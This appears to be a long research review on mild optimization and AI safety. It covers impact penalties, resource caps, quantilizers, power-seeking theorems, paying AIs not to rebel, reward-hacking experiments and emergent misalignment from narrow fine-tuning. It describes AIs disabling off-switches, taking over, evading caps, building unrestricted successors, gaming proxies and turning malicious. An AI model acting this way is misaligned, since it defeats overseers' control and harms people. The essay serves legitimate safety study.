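| Take over the factory | 1.5 | 20, 20, 20 | 30/30 | 0.83 | **0.90** |

With a weight of 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the robot walks around the vase, but at 0.6 it takes over the factory. No weight in this example makes the robot merely smash the vase, so lowering the weight slightly takes it straight from the most careful way of doing the job to the most drastic. Armstrong and Levinstein worried about this kind of jump.

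The method penalizes taking over the factory only because it counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, the robot could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on makes it better able to achieve almost any goal.

The robot's behavior also depends on the baseline it compares the world with. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop natural changes, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline is a world in which it never acted, the robot might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

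This comparison can miss delayed effects. In one of their examples, a robot that disables its off-switch gets a penalty of 1 instead of 250, because it could still have disabled the switch after idling for one step. Simulating several steps ahead fixes this case. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later extended the method to larger game worlds in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, but choosing the weight remained a problem.

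Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the weight after each action, raising it when they observe harm and lowering it when they don't. This controls the average rate of harm over time, but offers little protection if the first failure is irreversible.

### Little impact, severe suffering

A working impact penalty should prevent an AI from settling a galaxy with suffering workers, because doing so would change an enormous number of facts and vastly increase what the AI can do. The penalty would have to count distant and delayed effects, though, because launching one small probe changes very little on Earth.

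The penalty should also stop an AI from imposing a tyranny on a free world. But if the tyranny already exists, doing nothing leaves it in place, so the penalty falls on an AI that frees people. With the wrong baseline, an AI rewarded for getting prisoners out of a labor camp might even take them back afterwards, just as the robot returned the vase to the conveyor belt.

One reply is that an early AI probably shouldn't overthrow governments on its own initiative, and that its operators can approve exceptions. That is sensible in general, but on the oppressed Earth the operators work for the regime, so they probably wouldn't approve overthrowing it.

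The hardest case is a single data center of suffering minds. Suppose the factory robot can also find a better route by running detailed simulations of the factory on its own server, with simulated workers who suffer. If this raises the task reward to 1.2 and leaves the three extra goals at 10, 10 and 10, the penalty is zero and this option beats all the others at both weights in the table. Bostrom calls such cases "mind crime". In an example from *Superintelligence 12*, an AI simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them, without having to change much outside the computer.

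Armstrong and Levinstein's measures have the same gap. Their list of facts can't include the AI's own electricity use, which would differ simply because the AI was on. It can include the electricity use of a much larger area if the AI's share is too small to stand out. Another of their measures is how much evidence an ideal observer, perhaps 50 years later, would need to tell whether anyone had switched the AI on. They illustrate the idea with an inhabitant of 19th-century London who left no trace and therefore probably had very little impact. But that person may have spent years in agony without leaving any record of it. An AI that tormented minds would reduce its impact on this measure by deleting them afterwards.

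Armstrong and Levinstein describe a version of the penalty that might let designers include the welfare of minds. In this version, the AI must make little difference to a large set of utility functions, ideally including everything people care about. The penalty should then cover suffering in a sealed building if people care about it and the AI recognizes it. But the AI would need a description of what people care about, which Yudkowsky wanted to keep out of early AIs. It would also be penalized for relieving suffering on a large scale.

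Defenders can fairly say that a penalty prevents most of the harm if it confines suffering to one building instead of a galaxy, but there may be many such buildings. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and even propose to exploit this. In their example, two AIs each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each assumes that the other is off, in which case its own answer would have no effect, but together they deflect the asteroid. Harmful contributions could add up in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein propose to address this by making each AI indifferent to the others, but they acknowledge that this is a patch.

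### Resource caps

A resource cap is simpler because it doesn't require a theory of what counts as a change. It would prevent the worker galaxy for as long as people could enforce it.

A cap on computing resources wouldn't necessarily prevent an AI from creating suffering minds. An AI allowed to use one data center could fill it with as many of them as would fit. Designers could lower the cap, but useful work also needs computing power, so at some point they would have to restrict which programs the AI may run.

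A cap on an AI's resources also does little against the oppressed Earth, because it doesn't cover the regime's own prisons, weapons and police. An AI with modest resources could read people's messages and pick out dissidents for human guards to imprison.

An AI may have reasons to get around its resource cap. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) discusses the mismatched incentives that arise when an AI's resource limits differ from those of the people it works for. If the AI stops for good when its budget runs out, it might treat running out as a catastrophe, even though its owner could easily replace it. It could try to earn money or persuade someone to lend it computers.

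Defenders of caps can draw on *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025). Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but shows that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If that's right, a cap both slows an AI down and keeps it out of the situations where we have most reason to expect it to seek power.

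Developers might not adopt a strict cap. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* points out that they have commercial reasons to build AIs that do what users want, but probably none to take precautions against astronomical suffering. A cap would also make their products less capable.

### Goals that are easy to satisfy

A satiable goal might make a cap on resources unnecessary, since the AI would have no use for more. Bostrom objects that an AI with nothing else to do will keep using resources to become more certain that it has succeeded, as in the pink car and ten paperclips examples.

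This argument applies to an AI that maximizes a score with an upper limit. Even a tiny penalty for each check would change the result. Suppose the AI assigns a one-in-a-million chance to having miscounted its paperclips, and each recount halves the remaining doubt. If the penalty is a billionth of a point per recount, the AI recounts nine times and stops, because the tenth recount would gain it slightly less than the penalty. A deadline also helps. An AI whose only goal is for ten paperclips to exist at noon has no reason to do anything after noon, although it may still do a great deal before then.

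A true satisficer, by contrast, accepts any option that is good enough, so it can stop before it is certain of success. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives the example of an AI whose goal is an expected total of at least nine paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. He worries that turning itself into a maximizer would also be good enough, and might be easier than working out a complicated plan.

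In the discussion below the article, a reader gives an example in which a satisficer's only acceptable option is to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer, needs to expect at least nine paperclips, and a game show offers her a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or wait for ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximizer she would wait for the ten, which raises her expectation to nine, so she has to rewrite herself before the game begins.

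Other readers replied that a takeover would provoke resistance, so a satisficer might prefer to make modest requests that people would probably grant. One also suggested giving the AI a score of 1 if it has between eight and eleven paperclips and 0 otherwise, so that it has a reason not to become something that makes as many as possible.

Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximizers, unless designers find exceedingly good ways to stop satisficers from becoming maximizers. This seems too strong, because his argument shows only that becoming a maximizer is often acceptable to a satisficer, which may have many other acceptable options. Its choice then depends on how it breaks ties. If it picks among the acceptable options in proportion to how often people would choose each one, it behaves much like a quantilizer.

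A satiable goal with a small penalty on resource use should remove the motive for the worker galaxy. Without the penalty, the AI might become a protector that uses a galaxy to guard its paperclip. A data center of suffering minds could still arise if simulating them were an easy way to reach the threshold. A satiable goal also would not prevent the oppressed Earth, because "keep this government in power" is itself satiable.

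Gloor suggested fail-safe measures, including simple, unambitious backup goals. In a later comment on *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Gloor called most of these ideas inapplicable and too "clumsy", and preferred research on bargaining and threats.

### Which mild rules still favor keeping options open

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem raises a broader doubt about whether mild optimization keeps an AI from acquiring resources. They illustrate the theorem with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go one way and die, or go the other way and get a cherry or an apple. If we give these three outcomes scores of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order, we get six goals. A maximizer stays alive under the four goals that give a fruit the highest score and dies under the other two.

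The theorem generalizes this count to "retargetable" decision rules, which designers can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as the goal. If each setting that leads to death has *n* rearranged versions that lead to survival, and these groups of *n* don't overlap, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

Maximization is only one of the rules that qualify. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the result also covers:

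- an agent that picks the worst outcome;
- one that favors better outcomes without always choosing the best;
- one that draws several options at random and takes the best of them;
- a satisficer;
- a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every option the same probability.

In the Pac-Man example, a satisficer that accepts any score above 3 always survives under two of the six goals. Under the other four, it is equally likely to die or get a fruit. If all six goals are equally likely, it dies a third of the time, as do the maximizer and an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random.

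The result is less strange than it sounds, because the agents in the model are mild only in choosing which outcome to pursue, and are fully competent at reaching it. Turner and Tadepalli point out that driving to a random destination is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

The proof for quantilizers covers only those that start from a uniform distribution. It therefore doesn't cover the version that safety researchers recommend, because the human behavior that Taylor's design would start from is far from uniform. Suppose one in a hundred human plans involves seizing a power plant. With *q* at one tenth, a quantilizer will seize the plant at most one time in ten, whatever its goal is, so no rearrangement of the goal can make seizure the more likely choice.

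Others doubt that such theorems show much about dangerous AIs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would help with many of his goals, but this doesn't mean he would rob a bank. To support the usual fears, a theorem would have to show that AIs seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already argued that Turner and Tadepalli's result concerns something weaker, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad also objects to models that assume little about the designers, who have some judgment about which goals to choose. Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that people will build unaligned AIs that seek power.

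The theorem also has little bearing on the severe tail in particular. An AI that kept its options open might acquire enough resources to cause suffering across a galaxy, but the theorem doesn't imply that it would have a reason to create minds or make them suffer.

### Unrestricted successors

Other limited AIs, like quantilizers, might build a maximizer to do the job for them. In the discussion of Armstrong's article, one reader pointed out that the maximizer might keep gathering resources after the original AI had met its goal.

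Each limit has its own version of this problem. A cap on one AI's computers doesn't automatically cover a company that the AI persuades somebody to found. Attainable utility preservation tracks what the AI itself could do, so in principle a robot could build a second robot without penalty if this left the first robot's ability to achieve its extra goals unchanged.

Defenders can answer that everything a successor does is also an effect of the AI that built it. A good impact measure would count those effects, and a good cap would count the successor's resources. Armstrong and Levinstein add that an AI committed to low impact should make sure its future copies are too. They don't find this argument fully reassuring, because the AI calculates *R* with its own probability estimates. If it changed how it made those estimates, it might wrongly conclude that its impact was tiny.

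Even a small chance that the AI hands over to an unrestricted successor could remove the advantage that the hopeful claim relies on. In the earlier worked example, replacing a maximizer with a quantilizer cut the chance of extinction at least 5,000-fold and the chance of the severe outcome at least ten-million-fold. If the guarantee fails 1% of the time because the AI hands over to that same maximizer, the chance of extinction is about 0.5% and the chance of the severe outcome is about one in 100,000. Both are about 100 times lower than with the maximizer alone, so the limit is still well worth having, but it no longer reduces the chance of the severe outcome by more than it reduces the chance of extinction.

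### Paying an AI not to rebel

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AIs to value each extra unit of money or computing power less than the last. Such an AI would prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have bad goals, people might be able to pay it not to rebel.

Suppose an AI has an even chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If it values every unit of resources equally, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to dissuade it. If instead its satisfaction with *x* dollars is *x*/(*x* + 100), which can never exceed 1, an even chance of the universe is worth about 0.5 to it, and it would prefer any certain payment above $100. The price would rise to about $900 if its chance of success were 90%, and to about $100,000 at 99.9%. These prices depend entirely on the invented formula,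 but they show why the idea is attractive.

If an AI's rebellion had a 100% chance of success, no payment short of the whole universe would be enough to prevent it. Forethought accepts that the proposal won't work for AIs nearly certain to win, and intends it for earlier ones that might fail. One reader worried that paying these earlier AIs would deprive people of warning shots, since the first AI to rebel would then be one nobody could stop. The reply was that an AI could reveal convincing evidence of its bad goals in return for payment, which would warn people without the damage of a rebellion.

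Like a resource cap, the proposal could prevent an AI from filling a galaxy with suffering, at least while rebellion remains risky. But it wouldn't stop an AI from accepting a modest payment and spending it on a data center full of suffering minds, or from working for a dictator who paid it reliably. Extreme caution would also make an AI less useful for work that requires taking risks.

Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic that training can produce this attitude. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tried to train it into AI systems with twelve "constitutions", documents that describe the character an AI should have. As a side effect, the systems became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. The paper advises developers not to rely on such training for safety until they understand how the two tendencies are connected.

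## Experiments on limiting optimization in working AI systems

Limits on search are the easiest to test because an experimenter can often change how hard a system searches by changing one number. In best-of-*n* selection, for example, a system picks the highest-scoring of *n* options, so it optimizes harder when *n* is 75 than when *n* is five. Most recent experiments look for reward hacking, in which a system scores better on a proxy without doing better at what its designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking partly to strong search, which pushes a system toward unusual cases where the proxy is least accurate.

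### A robot arm with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a simulated robot arm. A control model proposes *n* short movements. A second program, the verifier, predicts where each would lead and scores it, half for progress on the task and half for safety. The arm carries out the highest-scoring movement.

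The researchers ran 60 task cases ten times each and gave the verifier one of three faults. The verifier either had object positions wrong by around 10 cm, or simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. A run counted as a violation if the arm broke any safety rule, such as by touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand.

With no selection, the arm completed the task safely in 43.8% of episodes and broke a rule in 10.3%. Choosing from 75 movements with an accurate verifier changed these figures to 49.8% and 4.5%. With the faulty verifiers, they averaged 47.0% and 9.1%. Most of the safety benefit disappeared, but a hard search was still slightly better than none.

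Some tasks went much worse. In one group of tasks near people, where the verifier's simulated arm responded too strongly, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 raised the violation rate from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked out such examples after seeing the results, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

The remedy they tested is soft best-of-*n*, which picks at random among the *n* candidates but favors those with higher scores. A setting called β controls how strongly. At zero the scores make no difference, and at very high values the method becomes ordinary best-of-*n*. With 75 candidates, the results were:

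| Verifier's fault | Top score: safe completion | Top score: violations | Soft selection: safe completion | Soft selection: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arm too weak (β = 16)** | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| **Arm too strong (β = 8)** | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| **Noisy positions (β = 2)** | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |

Khattar and colleagues call this a "modest mitigation", which seems right. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes, so the largest fall in violations is about 16 episodes, and some of that may be chance. The best β also depended on which fault the verifier had, and designers wouldn't usually know that in advance.

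Like ordinary best-of-*n*, soft selection can multiply a movement's probability by at most *n*. But the arm chooses a movement up to 40 times in an episode, so this cap does little to limit what happens over a whole episode.

Rejecting every movement that the verifier predicts to be unsafe would also not be enough. When the researchers applied that rule to saved decisions from the runs with noisy positions, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. The larger search found more movements that the verifier wrongly predicted to be safe.

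The researchers also tuned the weights on the safety and progress scores to maximize the average true score. With noisy positions, the best fit gave safety a weight of zero. Safe completions rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. These differences are small, but the zero weight is a concern for preventing rare harms because it means that tuning a system for average performance can remove a safety signal altogether.

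### Language models that pick the best of many answers

The same pattern appears in language models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, as selection gets stronger, the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, an intermediate strength of selection is best, much as in the Goldilocks' Law of Marklund and colleagues.

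One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a proxy that was accurate except among its top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a worse response. Even when this error affected only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection from about 50 or more candidates earned about 10% more true reward than always choosing the candidate with the highest proxy score.

A second experiment used proxies trained on preference data, some of it deliberately mislabeled, to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. It treated a larger reward model's scores as the true ones. When reward hacking appeared, tuning the strength of selection again avoided the decline in true scores. It was best not to select at all when the proxy always conflicted with the true scores.

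Khalaf and colleagues point out that their tuning method needs a sample of true scores. That requirement is reasonable when a slower but better judge is available, but it makes the method of little help with an outcome that nobody has seen.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) make the scores more pessimistic without weakening the search. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. If the network predicts badly for a new answer, the answer is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. In one example, this moved a long, wrong answer to a problem about laundry from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom.

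The experiments tested the method on a small Llama model from Meta, with up to 512 answers per question. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the pessimistic correction, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell to 81.1% with 512 answers.

BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, was a harder test because the small network had trained only on GSM8K. Accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone, but with the correction it fell only to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer did best, at 22.1%.

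This suggests that the correction could help prevent plans that are both harmful and bizarre. It would do less to prevent harms that look ordinary, because it penalizes unfamiliarity and a cruel practice can be very familiar. Yu and colleagues found that larger versions of the small network worked slightly worse, apparently because they also learned to predict unusual answers.

All these methods limit selection by restricting the number of candidates or the weight given to a score. Limiting the size of a change can be much less effective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt contained vocabulary that the judge tended to score highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

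### Training harder and thinking longer

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on a set of small grid games converted to text. Each game tracks an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which reflects what the designers wanted. The models played 100 episodes of each game without being told the goal.

In a game with a shortcut through a hazardous area, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on observed reward and 13.39 on hidden reward. In a boat race, it repeatedly stepped on and off a tile that gave a reward instead of completing laps. Training smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward widened the gap between observed and hidden reward, because the models settled into a rewarded behavior before trying anything safer.

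Thinking longer seems to have had the opposite effect. In the boat race, the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before acting completed laps and scored 48.42 on hidden reward, while the ordinary version scored −9.06. GPT-5-mini improved from 12.66 to 21.2 when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from medium to high.

"How hard an AI optimizes" therefore covers at least two things, how strongly it was trained on a proxy and how much it thinks before each action, and limiting the thinking could make an AI behave worse. This fits Google DeepMind's objection that limiting search weakens planning in general. But thinking time may not explain the difference between the two Qwen versions. They were also trained differently, and giving the ordinary version room for longer answers didn't help.

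A good score on hidden reward can also be misleading. In a game about accepting interruption, the reasoning version of Qwen scored extremely well only because it misidentified the interruption tile as an object to collect and walked into it.

### Quantilizers in three games

Carey had tested quantilizers themselves in 2019, in three games with deliberately flawed proxies:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill. There were 901 human demonstrations.
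- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. The maximizer leaned until it fell over. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, but the designers don't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points forever. The maximizer did exactly that. There were 380 demonstrations.

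The quantilizers learned to imitate only the demonstrations with the best proxy scores, while a plain imitator learned from all of them. The quantilizers beat the maximizer in every game, but they clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper when *q* was 0.01. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than the imitator.

Only Video Pinball met the conditions for a useful guarantee, so the theory had suggested a different ranking. The number of demonstrations may partly explain the mismatch. The top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

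This is also a problem for the guarantee. An ideal quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability under its base distribution, but a neural network trained on four games of pinball may do things that none of the players did. Carey notes that the trained agents only approximate a quantilizer and may therefore fall short of the guarantee. An everyday mistake might lower the score by a few points, but for an outcome whose probability is supposed to stay below one in ten billion, a small error in the approximation could matter more than the choice of *q*.

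### Impact penalties in SafeLife

Researchers have tested impact penalties in SafeLife, a video game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. An agent earns rewards for creating or removing cells of certain colors but not for leaving green cells alone, so damage to green cells counts as a side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, reported that ordinary agents performed well but tended to cause large side effects.

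Turner and colleagues penalized agents for changing their ability to pursue one randomly generated extra goal. In four tasks, these agents caused 28%, 75%, 63% and 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without the penalty. They earned clearly less reward than the unpenalized agent in only one task, and in the last task, where new cells kept appearing at random, they earned 11% more.

A cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state led to fewer side effects in two of the tasks. But in the world with random new cells, the agent with this penalty usually wandered and got no reward.

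Armstrong and Levinstein had worried that there might be no useful setting between an AI that does nothing and one that does too much, but SafeLife had one. Increasing the penalty fivefold made the agents more cautious, and larger increases made them stop moving entirely. The researchers could test these penalties safely because a failed attempt damaged only a few colored cells.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) uses the same game but trains a separate safety agent, which is meant to carry over to new tasks. Turner's method is given no information about which changes are bad, but this agent learns from SafeLife's own record of side effects, a kind of record nobody has outside a game.

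In SafeLife, every harm that counts is a visible change to the world, which suits an impact penalty very well. The game has no equivalent of an AI that runs suffering simulations inside its own server and leaves everything else alone, so we can learn little from these results about the case where impact penalties looked weakest.

### Do language models respect an upper limit?

A satiable goal is useful only if the AI stops when it has enough. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether this happens, using tasks modeled on homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within a healthy range.

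In the simplest task, a language model has to keep a number near a target. At each step, the number changes by a random amount between −5 and +3, so it falls by one on average, and the model can add any amount to it. The model earns a point for each unit it adds. If the number is more than ten units from the target, the model loses ten points for every unit of distance. At 30 units above the target, it would lose 300 points at every step, so it can't gain by overshooting.

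Another task has two such numbers. In a third, the model divides up to ten units per step between two totals with diminishing returns, where an even balance is best. The researchers ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini ten times each, with 100 steps per run, and showed them all their past actions and rewards.

The models succeeded in some runs. In others, they often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then began adding more and more to a number that was already too high, or pursued one objective and neglected the other. They could wait when they had one number to manage, but had trouble doing so when they had two.

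Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures resemble runaway optimization, not just confusion. They also allow that the models may have been copying their own earlier actions, which seems at least as likely. The difference matters for the hopeful claim because a model that is repeating its earlier actions will overshoot its target but has no reason to acquire new resources or resist anyone who tries to stop it.

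Both models were small and are now old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes more recent agents that managed a fictional hedge fund and mostly kept to their goal when the researchers pressured them to abandon it. But these agents often drifted too when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. The fund's goal was to maximize profit, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer models respect an upper limit.

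In the BioBlue task with the two totals, the program also rejected any request for more than ten units per step, so even a model that had lost track of its goal couldn't exceed that cap. This slightly supports enforcing limits from outside the model, although the task gave the models no way around the cap.

Limiting one part of a flawed goal doesn't make it a good goal. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent meant to sort items into a useful hierarchy. The agent raised its score by creating ever smaller groups, until those at the deepest levels held one item each. Its developers limited the number of levels and added another measure of quality. In 15 runs totaling more than 150 attempts, the agent never met all three of their standards at once.

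### Harms too rare to sample

These experiments measure average harm under moderate optimization pressure. *Optimizing the Score* quantifies this pressure for best-of-*n*, which departs from its base distribution by at most ln(*n*) − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats. This bound is about 3.3 nats for each choice the robot arm made and 5.2 for the largest selection in the tests of pessimistic scoring. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 departs by 4.6 nats, so the pressure in these experiments is comparable to what mild optimizers might use for a single decision.

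The small number of trials is a bigger problem. Ruling out a one-in-a-trillion harm takes three trillion decisions, and by the same rule, 600 robot episodes could rule out only harms more common than one in 200. Khalaf and colleagues scored about ten million responses, enough to detect most things that happen once in a million but about 300,000 times too few to rule out a one-in-a-trillion harm.

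Testing the hopeful claim is harder still, because it requires comparing two reductions. In the AI project from the first section, a limit on search cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% and the chance of torment from 0.1% to 0.001%. If experimenters built a game with the same probabilities and harmless stand-ins for both outcomes, then ran it 600 times without the limit and 600 times with it, they should see about 60 and 30 cases of "extinction", and probably no "torment" in either group. They would need a million runs with the limit to expect ten cases of "torment".

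This experiment is feasible because simulated games can run a million times. It would be a good test of whether a trained quantilizer keeps rare outcomes as rare as they should be in theory. We couldn't use it to estimate how likely the real outcomes are, because the experimenters would have chosen the probabilities in the game.

None of the experiments above measured the severity of failures separately from their frequency. In the robot study, brushing against a hand and crushing it would each count as one violation. Its closest measure to severity was the number of episodes with two or more unsafe choices that the verifier had missed, and these became more common as the number of candidates grew. Yu and colleagues marked answers only as right or wrong.

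SafeLife records the size of the damage, at roughly four points for each green pattern the agent disturbs, but Turner and colleagues reported averages. An agent that disturbs one pattern in each of 100 episodes gets the same average as an agent that disturbs none in 99 episodes and 100 in the last. BioBlue tracked how far each number strayed from its target, which also measures size, but the researchers identified the kinds of failure by reading the logs. In either experiment, a penalty that halved the average might have prevented many small failures without preventing the worst ones.

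## Experiments on how easily AI systems acquire malicious traits

The argument that the worst futures are small targets depends on the assumption that developers are unlikely to accidentally build an AI that wants suffering. Researchers can test part of this assumption by making a small change to a language model's training, then counting how often it gives malicious answers.

### A sign error in 2019

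One such change happened by mistake while researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the method. People picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the language model was trained to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. A KL penalty kept its output close to ordinary language.

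Then a rewrite of the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The model normally maximizes *r* − *β*KL, where *r* is the reward and *β* is the weight of the penalty for moving away from natural language. Flipping the reward would usually have produced gibberish, because it reverses the whole expression to −*r* + *β*KL and turns the penalty into a reward. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, which apparently changed it back and left −*r* − *β*KL. The model was then trained to produce the lowest-reward text that still read like normal English.

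The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model quickly learned to write only such text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop the training, as Toyota's workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

The accident is a small, real version of the SignFlip thought experiment. It also shows that optimization makes an error worse only up to a point. Even with the correct sign, models trained without the penalty wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". The penalty kept the reversed model's text meaningful enough to be obscene. The project's usual KL target for this task was 10 nats, which is enough to make a model write only a kind of text that originally appeared once in 22,000 continuations.

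People's ratings already recorded what they disliked, so the model didn't have to discover it. This supports Yudkowsky's advice to keep descriptions of the worst outcomes out of an AI's objective.

### Narrow training, broad malice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model can turn malicious without a reversed sign. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained unrequested security flaws. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear in two control groups, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes.

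*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result from training on bad advice. The team wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of these subjects, but not after training on correct answers to the same questions. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

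Wang and colleagues tested their models on 44 questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. The model trained on insecure code gave such answers about 15% of the time. They also cite Edward Turner and colleagues, who got a much smaller 14-billion-parameter model to give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time.

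Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment when the OpenAI team rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it carries much less information than a written example. The team infers that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Once a model can represent many characters, specifying a bad one takes few bits.

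### Villains in the training data

Language models learn from text that is full of fictional villains, cruel people and sarcastic advice. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found that several patterns had become stronger. The most important, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

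Their explanation is that a model can fit a set of bad answers efficiently by becoming more like a character who would give them, and so picks up that character's other habits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports this with experiments on four open-weight models. Strengthening individual patterns inside the models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

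A model may not need new training to play a malicious character. In examples from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a prompt put Google's Gemma 2 27B into a sadistic role, and adjusting its internal activity toward its usual assistant character brought it back out. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often either step works.

The malicious character is also less coherent than a single persona would be. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad answers and asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each. They also asked the models to choose whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted them better.

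The models trained on risky financial, medical or sports advice gave at least one harmful answer to 87–93% of the questions, and nearly always chose the misaligned description of themselves. Those trained on insecure code gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, those trained on security advice to 97%, and those trained on legal advice to 92%, but all three always chose the aligned description, so asking a model whether it is malicious is not a reliable test.

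*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data also become worse at playing characters in general. The models chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers to a repeated question varied more while they were playing the same role. A character this unstable seems unlikely to be able to carry out a long plan.

### How strong and how robust the effect is

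*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests. The researchers fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and hostility toward humans. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. A score of 0 means fine-tuning changed nothing, and a score of 1 means the model now always misbehaves.

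The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and the controls scored close to zero. The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging, but the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, and this may explain its result. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its high score may reflect incompetence.

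Of the eight behaviors, hostility toward humans is the closest to wanting people to suffer, though it isn't the same thing. Scores for hostility ranged from 0.462 for Ministral to zero for Qwen3.8. Deception rose more consistently across the models.

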